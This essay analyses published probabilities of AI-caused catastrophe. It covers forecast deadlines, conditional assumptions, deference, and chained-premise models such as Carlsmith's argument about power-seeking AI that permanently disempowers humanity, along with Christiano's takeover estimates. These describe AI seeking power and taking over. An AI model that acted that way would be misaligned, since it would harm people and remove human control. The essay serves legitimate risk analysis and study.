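The Forecasting Research Institute asks AI models the same question with several deadlines, so its dashboard AIRO shows how much a probability can change when only the deadline does. AIRO uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and takes no more than one model from each family. At the launch in September 2026, these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. *Automated AI Risk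 Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes the weekly procedure, in which each model chooses its own web searches, reads sources, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and a list of its main sources.

AIRO's published forecast is the unweighted median of four models' forecasts, which is the average of the middle two. For an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050, the forecasts ran from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The middle two must average 6% and neither can exceed 7.5%, so neither can be below 4.5%. Opus 5's forecast was well below the other three, but the median would have been the same if it had been 4%. All four models come from just two companies and may share blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent forecasters.

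The table compares AIRO's medians for an AI-caused global catastrophe with those of experts on the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Each yearly figure is the constant annual risk that would produce the increase since the previous deadline.

| Deadline | AIRO | Yearly risk since previous deadline | LEAP experts | Yearly risk since previous deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.01% | – | – |
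| by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.14% | 0.3% | 0.07% |
| by 2050 | 6% | 0.29% | 2% | 0.09% |
| by 2100 | 12.3% | 0.14% | 5% | 0.06% |

AIRO's figures for the first and last deadlines differ by a factor of more than a thousand, although the same models produced them on the same day. For 2050, the highest and lowest estimates from individual models differ by a factor of five.

The experts' medians fit a constant risk quite well. Extending their 0.3% by 2030 at the same rate gives about 4.8% by 2100, close to their actual 5%. AIRO's medians fit poorly. At a constant rate, its 12-month figure would grow to only about 0.7% by 2100 and its 2050 figure to about 17%, while the models' actual forecast for 2100 is 12.3%. The yearly risk in AIRO's forecasts rises until some time before 2050 and then falls, as it would if the forecasts put the greatest danger around the arrival of much more capable AI. This reading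 is rough because the medians at different dates may come from different models.

The speed of AI progress also affects when the experts expect the danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert who assumed slow progress gave 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. With rapid progress by 2030, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute calls this a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 figure rises about twelvefold. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel argued that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt.

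In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark, ForecastBench. This result supports AIRO's 12-month forecasts much better than its forecasts for 2100, because forecasts can be scored only once their answers are known. AIRO also covers smaller harms, such as AI-related incidents that cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Harford considers this an advantage, since people can observe smaller losses and may learn from them about larger ones.

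AIRO runs weekly, so its figures also need the date of the forecast. Harford puts the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 at less than 5%, while the figure at launch was 6%. He may be citing a later run, although his 8.5% for a catastrophe from any cause matches the launch figure.

### Deadlines that change in retelling

A forecaster's deadline can be lost or changed when other people repeat the figure. In a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, the median answer for human extinction caused by superintelligent AI was 5% by 2100. A later academic review included the survey with a note that it had given no time frame. Aird thinks the note is wrong, based on the survey's original wording. Ord's figure of about 10% for an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI has a deadline of 2120 in Aird's database, but the commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* remembered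 Ord's estimates as being for 2100.

Hubinger's deadline, "within the next decade", became 2030 within days. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes those words but a few paragraphs later restates the claim as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". Chen's (2026) headline, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, gives the same date and attributes the warning to Coxon. It combines Hubinger's percentage with Coxon's earlier date, probably because the article quotes both. Coxon's remark, that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", contains no percentage.

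Two other reports made smaller changes. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) has "within the next decade" in its text but "within the decade" in the summary above it, which a reader could easily take to mean by 2030. Maxwell kept the ten years in the headline, but the page's summary for search engines and social media has only "in the future".

A 10% risk by 2030 is a much stronger claim than a 10% risk by 2036. If the annual risk is constant, a 10% risk by September 2036 would be about 4.4% by the end of 2030, or 3.4% if "by 2030" means before that year begins. A 10% risk by the end of 2030 would grow to about 22% by September 2036. Hubinger's probability for 2030 could be higher or lower than 4.4%, depending on when he expects superintelligence. If he expects it in 2033, his figure for 2030 might be close to zero.

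## The conditions a figure assumes

A figure can name its outcome and its deadline and still depend on what the speaker assumes will happen in the meantime. Most published figures rest on one of four assumptions, or a mixture of them, and speakers often leave readers to guess which:

- Somebody builds superintelligence. The figure leaves out every future in which nobody does.
- Nobody intervenes. Companies keep building more capable AI, and no one makes an effort to prevent the disaster.
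- Current policy continues. Existing laws and safeguards stay in place, but nobody adds to them.
- Nothing in particular. The figure is unconditional. It covers every future the speaker considers possible, so it already counts whatever people will probably do to reduce the danger.

### From a conditional figure to an unconditional one

The formula that linked Hubinger's conditional and overall probabilities works for any disaster D and any of these conditions A:

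P(D) = P(A) × P(D | A) + P(not A) × P(D | not A).

Suppose Emma and Frank both say the risk is 50% if somebody builds superintelligence. Emma thinks the chance of that happening by 2100 is 20%, and Frank thinks it is 90%. If they ignore the risk without superintelligence, Emma's unconditional figure is 10% and Frank's is 45%. A debate about alignment would not bring these figures closer, because Emma and Frank already agree about how dangerous superintelligence would be. If a list put Emma's conditional 50% next to Frank's unconditional 45%, she would look more worried than him.

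The risk without superintelligence adds most to the estimates of people who doubt that anyone will build it. If Emma and Frank both gave weaker AI a 5% chance of causing the disaster in a world without superintelligence, her total would rise from 10% to 14%, and his from 45% to 45.5%.

On his podcast (*Transcript for Sundar Pichai*), the computer scientist Lex Fridman, who puts his own p(doom) at about 10%, suggested comparing the risk with AI to the risk without it. This comparison requires D to include the destruction of civilisation by any cause, because otherwise the risk without AI would be zero by definition.

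A figure's conditions are easily lost when other people copy it. One widely used list of p(doom) values gives 10–90% for Holden Karnofsky, a former executive director of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The range comes from an essay he published in August 2022 about what would happen if transformative AI arrived very soon. He wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of AI takeover in that scenario below 10% or above 90%. He was describing how confident a reasonable person could be about takeover in that scenario, and the range does not account for how likely the scenario is.

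### If somebody builds superintelligence

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving gave about a 50% chance that "we all die because of the development of smarter-than-human AI systems". Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, added that he was not claiming precision and that the number reflected how many basic debates about AI remain open. Read literally, his statement gives the unconditional probability that somebody builds such systems and everyone dies as a result. But the list that includes Karnofsky's range records Irving's 50% as conditional on the creation of superintelligence.

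The two readings probably give similar figures in his case. *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, a summary of his interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that he expects full-blown superintelligence in roughly two to three years. If he considers it 90% likely, a conditional probability of 50% implies an unconditional one of at least 45%. For someone like Emma, the same ambiguity would change the figure by a factor of five.

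It's harder to tell how much intervention Irving's figure includes. His essay calls for a pause in AI development now, and he told 80,000 Hours that agreement among fewer than ten people might be enough to slow it down. If his 50% is conditional on somebody building superintelligence, it excludes futures in which a pause lasts for good. If it is unconditional, the chance of such a pause has already lowered it. He doesn't think survival depends entirely on a pause, though, since he said in the interview that the companies' plans for aligning superintelligence could work, although he knows of no strong argument that they will.

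Yudkowsky and Soares's book states its condition in its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" means superintelligence made with anything like today's methods. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to one of the book's critics, argues that the book's thesis is this conditional claim, not that readers should believe it with more than 90% confidence. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Soares and Yudkowsky, also expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with current methods, but they think a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert it.

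*The Problem* (2024), an earlier version of the text on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, also includes a condition about timing. It says that MIRI's research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade. Either condition, on timing or on methods, can be met without the other, because researchers might develop much better methods by 2029 or still be using today's methods in 2045.

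Someone can accept the book's title without having a p(doom) near 100%. If everyone dies whenever somebody builds superintelligence, and there is no other risk, then p(doom) is the probability that somebody builds it. A reader who is certain that the book is right, but gives an international ban a 40% chance of holding, has a p(doom) of 60%. So does a reader who doubts the book's claim and gives humanity a 40% chance of surviving superintelligence, but is certain that no ban will hold.

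The same list gives Yudkowsky's own p(doom) as more than 95%, without stating a condition. If the figure is unconditional, he must think a successful ban is very unlikely. If it is conditional on somebody building superintelligence, readers can't infer from it how likely he thinks a ban is to succeed.

In *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, Yudkowsky objects that people with the same number may have wildly different models, and that listeners need "action-conditional doom", the probability of doom given a particular course of action. He suggests instead asking people to name the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Of two people who both say 60%, one might answer that safety tests before release would be enough, and the other that only a worldwide ban would be.

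### If nobody intervenes

Christiano's probabilities for different outcomes, including 22% for AI takeover, are unconditional. When a reader asked whether they accounted for prevention, he replied that they included the fact that people will do their best to prevent the risk. Another reader put the probability of a bad outcome at 95% or more if AI governance is absent or mostly ineffective, and Christiano replied with conditional figures of his own.

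| Assumption | Outcome | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|---|
| none, so realistic efforts count | AI systems that humans build take over | about 15% |
| nobody makes any effort to avoid takeover | same | about 50% |
| nobody ever makes an effort, and nothing else goes wrong | AI systems eventually take over | perhaps 80–90% |

The difference between 15% and 50% shows that he expects people's response to remove about 70% of the risk from the systems they build. The rise from 50% to 80–90% is harder to interpret because it comes partly from a longer time horizon. The higher figure covers the indefinite future, so it includes takeovers by AI systems that nobody has designed yet.

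Christiano doubted that "no effort" was a coherent assumption. He thought that AI companies might solve the problem just because they want to make good products, and he found it hard to separate such voluntary measures from government regulation. A company might stop its AI system from deceiving customers purely for profit, and that work could still help to prevent a takeover. He imagined a future in which companies sell AI systems to the police and the armed forces, who use them to enforce the law and win wars, but nobody passes a set of new laws against AI. Someone who excluded policing as well as new laws could arrive at a higher probability.

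The reader who had said 95% then explained that the figure assumed that whatever people try would be inadequate for the actual danger, not that nobody would try. That assumption already makes disaster likely, since inadequate measures can end well only through luck. Christiano thought the gap between 95% and his 50% reflected a real disagreement about how hard takeover is to prevent. They probably did disagree, but the gap doesn't measure by how much, because he was imagining that nobody tried to prevent takeover, while the reader was imagining that people tried and failed.

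A low unconditional figure can depend entirely on the expectation that people will intervene. The software engineer known as 15, who founded the speech-synthesis site 15.ai, gave less than 1% for human extinction from AI by 2100 "because I expect humanity will always find ways to intervene". He could believe this and still think extinction would be likely if nobody intervened. According to PauseAI's list, Hinton's 10–20% assumes that AI is unregulated. The two figures are therefore not directly comparable, because the first already accounts for intervention and the second assumes there is no regulation.

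### If current policy continues

A forecast can also assume that people keep their existing safeguards and add no more. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts with the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years "under current trajectories" in 18 of 24 risk categories.

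The threshold for a catastrophe was much lower than in the Forecasting Research Institute's studies. *New paper*, a post announcing the results, puts it at more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The experts also estimated the risks with mitigations in place, and the risk of environmental harm still stayed above 10%, according to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. The headline result therefore assumes a course that the experts thought people could change, and it doesn't predict that people will stay on it.

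"Current trajectories" could mean that today's laws stay the same or that policy keeps developing at its usual pace. For example, some enforcement powers under the European Union's AI Act were due to take effect in August 2026, so a forecaster who assumed "current policy" that June would have had to decide whether to count them. Similarly, the question for the Harvard audience contained the word "unimpeded", so respondents had to decide what counts as an impediment.

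### Slow and rapid AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, ran its ninth survey from 19 May to 10 June 2026. AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the probability of an AI-related global catastrophe, both overall and under different assumptions about the speed of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both intellectual and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert put the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 at 5% without assuming either scenario, 2% assuming slow progress and 10% assuming rapid progress.

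The 5% should be an average of the risks in all the scenarios, weighted by how likely each one is. *Introducing LEAP* reports that in an earlier survey the average expert gave 28% to slow progress and 23% to rapid progress by 2030, which leaves 49% for something in between. If one person held all these views, and m is the risk in the middle scenario, then

0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × m + 0.23 × 10% = 5%,

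so m is about 4.4%. This is a plausible value, between the figures for slow and rapid progress. But medians from a group of people don't have to obey the formula, and the weights may not be probabilities at all. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match for reality in 2030. Someone might expect 23% of their colleagues to choose the rapid scenario without giving it a 23% chance of being right.

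The weights given to each scenario may also be out of date. Scott Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, before the end of the year, and AI then solved one. If an expert responded by raising their probability of rapid progress to 60% and lowering that of slow progress to 5%, their unconditional risk estimate would rise from 5% to about 7.6%, even though they considered each scenario as dangerous as before.

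AI's share of the risk also depends on the scenario. The median expert attributed about 67% of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI if progress is rapid, but only about 30% if it is slow. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without AI is hard to imagine. Part of the increase from 2% to 10% may therefore come from counting more catastrophes as AI-related, since almost any war would involve AI in a world full of highly capable systems. This broader counting can't easily explain the whole increase, because the total risk seems to rise too. The median estimate for a catastrophe from any cause was 15% with rapid progress. With slow progress, a 2% risk from AI at a 30% share suggests a total of about 7%.

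### Conditional forecasts and causal effects

The Forecasting Research Institute claims only that its scenarios allow it to "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid AI progress. A forecast that assumes rapid progress also reflects whatever else is likely to be true in a world where progress is rapid, and some of those other things may be responsible for the risk. Slowing AI down might therefore remove less of the danger than the gap between 2% and 10% suggests.

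Alexander uses an election to explain the problem. Suppose that in 2025 someone asks whether the American economy will be worse in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer could be yes even if a Democratic victory doesn't harm the economy. A bad economy under a Republican president would help the Democrats win and might then continue into 2027, so their victory would be a sign of economic trouble but not its cause.

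Speed could be a sign of danger in the same way. Imagine that the world's governments are equally likely to race each other to build powerful AI or to cooperate. If they race, the risk of catastrophe is 11%, and if they cooperate it is 1%. Speed itself makes no difference to the risk. But progress is rapid in 90% of the futures with a race and in only 10% of the futures with cooperation, and otherwise it is slow. The conditional forecasts are then

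P(D | rapid) = 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1% = 10%,

P(D | slow) = 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%.

These figures are exactly the LEAP experts' medians, although speed has no effect on the risk in this example. A policy that slowed progress without ending the race would not reduce the risk. The real experts did give a causal reason for the difference, which is that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. They therefore probably think speed causes some of the gap, but we can't tell how much from their two percentages.

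Researchers could separate the two by asking more detailed conditional questions. In the example, the risk given a race is 11% whether progress is rapid or slow, so a forecaster who answered for each combination would see that speed doesn't matter. Ten variables with two possible values each give 1,024 combinations. Alexander points out that forecasting all of them would be an absurd amount of work for people but only a modest expense with AI forecasters. Researchers would still need to choose the variables carefully, because a question that fixed how well governments had adapted would hide the effect that the LEAP experts described.

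Nobody can rerun history to check a causal forecast about the real world. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on Civilization. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play it again many times to measure what that change causes. It is not yet clear how far the results apply to the real world. There is also some evidence that conditional questions are harder than ordinary ones, at least for AI models, which did significantly worse on them in a test the institute ran about a year before Alexander's article.

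Christiano's 50% for takeover with "no effort" makes sense only as a causal claim about what would happen in a world like ours if nobody tried to prevent it. Merely learning that nobody had ever tried to prevent a takeover might be reassuring, because the most likely explanation might be that AI had never given anyone cause for alarm.

### When warnings change the outcome

Asked about p(doom) on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that he was optimistic but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". These statements sound contradictory unless the conditions they assume are kept apart. He said the risk has a "self-modulating aspect", because if p(doom) became high enough, all of humanity would at some point work together to prevent the disaster. He gave no percentages, but the most natural reading is that his probability of disaster is high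 if nobody intervenes and much lower without that condition.

Let u be the risk if nobody intervenes, r the probability that people act in time, and e the share of the risk that their action removes. If they don't act, the risk stays at u, and if they do, it falls to u × (1 − e). The unconditional probability is therefore

P(D) = u × (1 − r × e).

Pichai argues that r rises with u. Suppose action would remove 80% of the risk. If u is 20% and people have only a 10% chance of acting, P(D) is about 18%. If u is 60% and the greater danger makes them 90% likely to act, P(D) is about 17%. Someone who considers AI three times as dangerous could therefore have a slightly lower p(doom).

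A successful warning also lowers P(D) without changing u, the risk if nobody intervenes. Suppose u is 50%, action would again remove 80% of the risk, and people have a 20% chance of acting. P(D) is then 42%. If a warning from scientists raises the chance of action to 70%, P(D) falls to 22%. A scientist who gave 42% before the warning and 22% after it would think people were more likely to act, but would not think AI was any safer without intervention. If the disaster never happened, critics might say the warning had been exaggerated, when it may have prevented the disaster.

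An accident involving AI would be a warning too, but it would also be evidence about the danger. If it raised u from 50% to 70% and the chance of action from 20% to 70%, P(D) would still fall, from 42% to about 31%. If it raised u by the same amount but the chance of action only to 40%, P(D) would rise to about 48%.

The LEAP experts expect both warning events and government responses. Their median probability that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 62%. They gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, but this didn't count as restricting a first release because the company had already released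 them. The experts' 5% probability of a catastrophe by 2100 presumably takes a good deal of intervention into account, so it shouldn't be read as the risk if governments do nothing.

Some of the forecasters thought smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of the world's people, but others disagreed. Pichai admitted that it is very hard to organise all of humanity around one goal. The reader who debated Christiano was also pessimistic about this, citing the world's response to COVID-19 and the race between AI companies.

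Irving's more basic objection to relying on a late response is that the main disputes about AI safety will probably not be settled until it is too late to change course. People respond to the danger they can see, so if he is right, the risk could be very high without ever looking high enough to unite them.

A published p(doom) can prompt people to reduce the risk, which makes an unconditional figure awkward to state. Suppose the risk would be 50% if nobody responded, and each percentage point in a widely trusted forecast prompts enough action to lower the risk by one point. A forecast of 40% would bring the risk down to 10%, and a forecast of 10% would bring it down to 40%. Only a forecast of 25% would match the risk that remained after people had responded. A forecaster who states the risk on the assumption that nobody responds can say 50%.

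## Personal belief, deference to others and model output

Two people can answer a question about the same outcome, by the same date and under the same conditions, and still give different kinds of number. Published doom probabilities come in at least five kinds:

- An independent impression is what someone believes from their own reasoning, before they adjust for what others think.
- An all-things-considered estimate is what they believe after giving weight to other people's views.
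- A model output is a probability that someone calculates from stated inputs, often by multiplying a chain of steps.
- A machine forecast comes from an AI system, as AIRO's figures do.
- A range of reasonable views covers the answers a speaker would take seriously, as Karnofsky's 10–90% does, and leaves open where the speaker stands within it.

A range can also mean that someone is unsure of their own belief. In 2023 an interviewer guessed that his own p(doom) was more than 10% and less than 90%. Jan Leike, now a co-lead of alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he would probably give the same range. The exchange appears in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The endpoints match Karnofsky's, but Leike was describing his own view.

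The labels can mislead too. Christiano called his 2023 figures "all-things-considered estimates", but he was answering a question about prevention and meant that they allowed for people's efforts to avoid disaster. He didn't say how much he had adjusted them towards other people's opinions.

### Hinton's two figures

In a 2024 video, Hinton gave both an independent impression and an all-things-considered estimate within a few sentences. He said he thought the existential threat was more than 50% likely, but "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". Taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew, he thought 10–20% was plausible. *Sources for “You have no idea how terrified AI scientists actually are”* traces the first figure to a clip on X.

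Some sources also give only one of Hinton's two figures. The book's supplement quotes the 50%, while The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* reports the 10–20%, as the chance of human extinction within three decades. Readers of the supplement would think Hinton's estimate was at least two and a half times as high as readers of The Conversation would.

Hinton didn't explain how he got from one number to the other. If he took a weighted average of his own 50% and other people's figures, his own view could have had at most 40% of the weight, because 40% of 50% is already 20%. For an average of 10%, it could have had at most 20%. On this reading, the lower figure mostly reflects what other people think, so it depends on whose opinions he counted and whether he had them right. Earlier in the same video, he put Yudkowsky's confidence at 99.999%, a figure disputed in the supplement.

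Hinton's own reasoning leads him to 50%, but he would bet on 10–20% after taking other people's opinions into account. Suppose another researcher reports 30% without adjusting for anyone else's opinion. This researcher seems more worried than Hinton if the 30% is compared with his 10–20%, but the comparable figure is his 50%, which makes Hinton the more worried of the two. Combining Hinton's 10–20% with the estimates of the people he deferred to also counts their opinions twice.

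### Carlsmith's chain of premises

The best-known model output in this debate comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report Carlsmith (2021) wrote at Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or political strategy, and that plan with a good grasp of how power would help them. The argument has six premises about the period up to 2070. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability that assumes all the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability that all the premises are true.

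| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use do seek power this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
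| The problem grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. He gives informal reasons for each input. For the fifth premise, for example, he notes that $1 trillion is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the end of human control, but that a world where runaway AI had done that much damage would already be in serious trouble.

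Even in 2021, his own estimate was slightly higher than 5%. He said he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking AI that causes a catastrophe without meeting all six premises, for example if scientists build it out of curiosity when nobody has a strong incentive to. He left out misuse. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he gave no new inputs in his note about the change.

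Small changes to the inputs add up quickly:

| Change to all six inputs | Result |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points lower | 1.6% |
| 5 points lower | 3.0% |
| none | 5.1% |
| 5 points higher | 8.4% |
| 10 points higher (the last stops at 100%) | 12.7% |

Few people could defend the difference between 40% and 45% for any of these premises, but adding five points to each raises the result from 5.1% to 8.4%. Changes to the lowest inputs affect the result most. Raising the fifth premise from 40% to 80% would double the result, while making the sixth certain would add only about a quarter of a percentage point. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high inputs, the results ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

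His inputs already include some deference. He worried that detailed stories about the future usually turn out wrong, and that most of his friends and colleagues were already concerned about AI. He tried to allow for both "hazily" in his probabilities. When a group of superforecasters later gave a much lower figure, he moved only a little towards it, partly because he had already allowed for thoughtful people being less worried than he was. So a model's output can be built from all-things-considered estimates at every step.

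The superforecasters worked through the same six premises in 2023. They were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three and much more optimistic about the rest. They put the sixth at 40%, compared with his 95%, although it is largely a value judgment about how bad a future would be in which humans had lost power for good. When asked directly, they gave the whole argument a probability of 1%, five times the 0.2% obtained by multiplying their median answers. The published figure can therefore depend heavily on the method, even when the group and the premises are the same.

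### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics think a long chain of steps lowers the final probability whatever the subject. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver described six "stages of doom" facing Donald Trump's campaign and gave him a 2% chance of the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Yudkowsky used this case to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, by the MIRI researcher Harms, lists the three mistakes that Yudkowsky says the fallacy involves.

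The first is to change one's mind too little after each step. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's suspicion that Silver imagined the later stages with the beliefs he held in 2015, instead of those he would hold after watching Trump get through the earlier ones. The same mistake can happen with AI. Suppose controlling AI is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it's hard, each of two safeguards fails 90% of the time, and if it's easy, each fails 10% of the time. Each safeguard then has a 50% chance of failing, and someone who multiplies 50% by 50% gets a 25% chance that both fail. But the failure of the first is evidence that control is hard, which raises the second's chance of failure from 50% to 82%. The probability that both fail is therefore 41%.

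The second mistake is to treat a step as necessary when there are other ways to reach the same outcome. The third comes from people's reluctance to give extreme probabilities. Someone who cautiously gives every step 80% gets a total of 26% after six steps and 11% after ten, even if every step was nearly certain.

Harms finds all three mistakes in the 2.6% estimate by the reviewer who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. The reviewer multiplies five probabilities: 90% that somebody builds superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training fails to align them, 30% that better methods fail too, 40% that no near miss leads people to shut the AI down, and 80% that the AI can defeat humanity. Raising both 30% inputs to 50% would make the result 7.2%.

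Bentham's Bulldog replies that he did assume the earlier failures at each step, and that people also make the opposite error of accepting a long story without multiplying at all. Harms is not satisfied, and gives an example of how easily a chain can also mislead by overstating the risk. If humanity must survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and someone gives each year a 99% chance of survival, the chance of dying at some point is 63%. That person, too, has picked a safe-looking number for each step without thinking about what the world would be like by then. Splitting either survival or doom into many required steps makes that outcome look unlikely.

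Carlsmith answered this objection in his report. He argued that an argument with few premises can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that showing one method may be biased doesn't show that another is better. He also tried a shorter chain, which gave about 4.6%. It assigned a 65% chance that the systems become feasible, 35% that safe ones are much harder to build, and 20% that the unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe. This is weak evidence that the length of the chain makes no difference, because he had tried to keep his answers consistent.

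In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a forum discussion of an early version of Carlsmith's report, one critic pointed out that a 5% risk implies 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed to the critic far too confident given how the world looks. Carlsmith expected most people who disagreed with the total to disagree with his inputs too, so he thought it would be more useful to argue about those. He also doubted that disasters outside the six premises made up more than about half of the risk. Another participant, who had used chains of up to four steps in forecasting, said that such chains often correct people's tendency to overestimate the chance that a tense situation will lead to something dramatic, such as a war.

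Other people's answers to Carlsmith's premises suggest that both sides are partly right. Nate Soares, who calls 5% much too low in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, gave 85%, 95% and 95% for a chain of three steps, which multiply to about 77%. If he had given 95% to each of six steps, the product would still have been 74%, so Carlsmith's 5% comes mainly from the probabilities he assigned. But Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, put the overall risk at 65%, although his answers to the six premises multiply to 44%. He was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy and evidently didn't regard the product as his real belief. A list of p(doom) values could include either number.

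### From 2.76% to 17.42%

An author on the Effective Altruism Forum calculated a p(doom) in 2025 and again in 2026, and most of the difference came from a change in how the author deferred to others. The calculation starts from a list of claims that would each help to avoid doom if true, such as "AGI isn't coming soon". In 2025 the author's probabilities for these claims gave a 30.63% chance of doom by 2040. The author then multiplied this by 0.75 because earlier predictions of the end of the world had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters were much less worried, and by 0.6 because AI developers and government officials were behaving as if the danger was small. The result was 2.76%.

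The author called these multipliers Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor multiplies the odds of an event, not its probability. Applied to the odds, the same three numbers would have given 3.8%. A commenter noticed a bigger problem. The three numbers multiply to 0.09, so no argument about AI, however strong, could have brought the final answer above 9%. The choice of people to defer to was also doubtful. The superforecasters' figure was the 0.12% from the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, and another commenter pointed out that the institute had recruited that group for its scepticism.

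In 2026 the author's own estimate was 42.22%. This time the author dropped the first and third adjustments, having decided that insiders can miss or ignore a danger and that failed prophecies by cranks are a poor comparison for warnings from leading scientists. For the superforecasters, the author took a weighted average, giving 60% of the weight to their median of 0.88% and 40% to the estimate of 42.22%:

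0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%.

The old multipliers would have reduced the new 42.22% to 3.8%, and the new average would have reduced the old 30.63% to 12.8%. Most of the rise from 2.76% to 17.42% therefore has little to do with new evidence about AI, as the author acknowledges. The 2026 article gives the earlier result as 3.38%, starting from 37.5%, but this hardly changes the comparison.

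The author considers the 60% weight on the superforecasters largely arbitrary. One reason for not making it higher was that they had given AI only a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it achieved in July 2025. With a weight of 80%, which the author says was the case a year earlier, the answer would be about 9%. The type of average matters even more. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, a common alternative, gives about 4.9% instead of 17.4% with the same 60% weight. The two inputs are also for slightly different outcomes, since the superforecasters were estimating the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050.

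### One survey and several headlines

A model can also produce different headline probabilities from the same inputs. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay Bates posted on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name Froolow, adapts Carlsmith's chain to ask about a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at any time, assuming that somebody invents AGI. Forty-two people gave a probability for each step. Multiplying the typical answers for each step, without accounting for how much people's answers varied, gave 18.7%.

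Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers together. Just over half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, while about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Bates summarised the results with the geometric mean of the odds, which averages the odds on a logarithmic scale, and got 1.6%. The same answers could therefore support a headline of "about 19%", "probably below 3%" or "1.6%".

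Low results are common because one very low answer pulls down the whole product, and a high answer elsewhere can't make up for it. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% leaves that unchanged. Bates concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and that researchers should put more effort into finding out whether we do. If we don't, the danger is likely to be far greater than the average.

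This is useful for deciding what to investigate, but the 1.6% is a poor estimate of how likely the catastrophe is. If someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 40%, their overall probability of disaster is the ordinary average, about 20%, by the same formula that combines conditional probabilities. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 2.5%, and an insurer who used it to set prices would lose a lot of money. The arguments for this kind of mean are stronger when it is used to combine different people's opinions, though forecasters disagree about when to use it.

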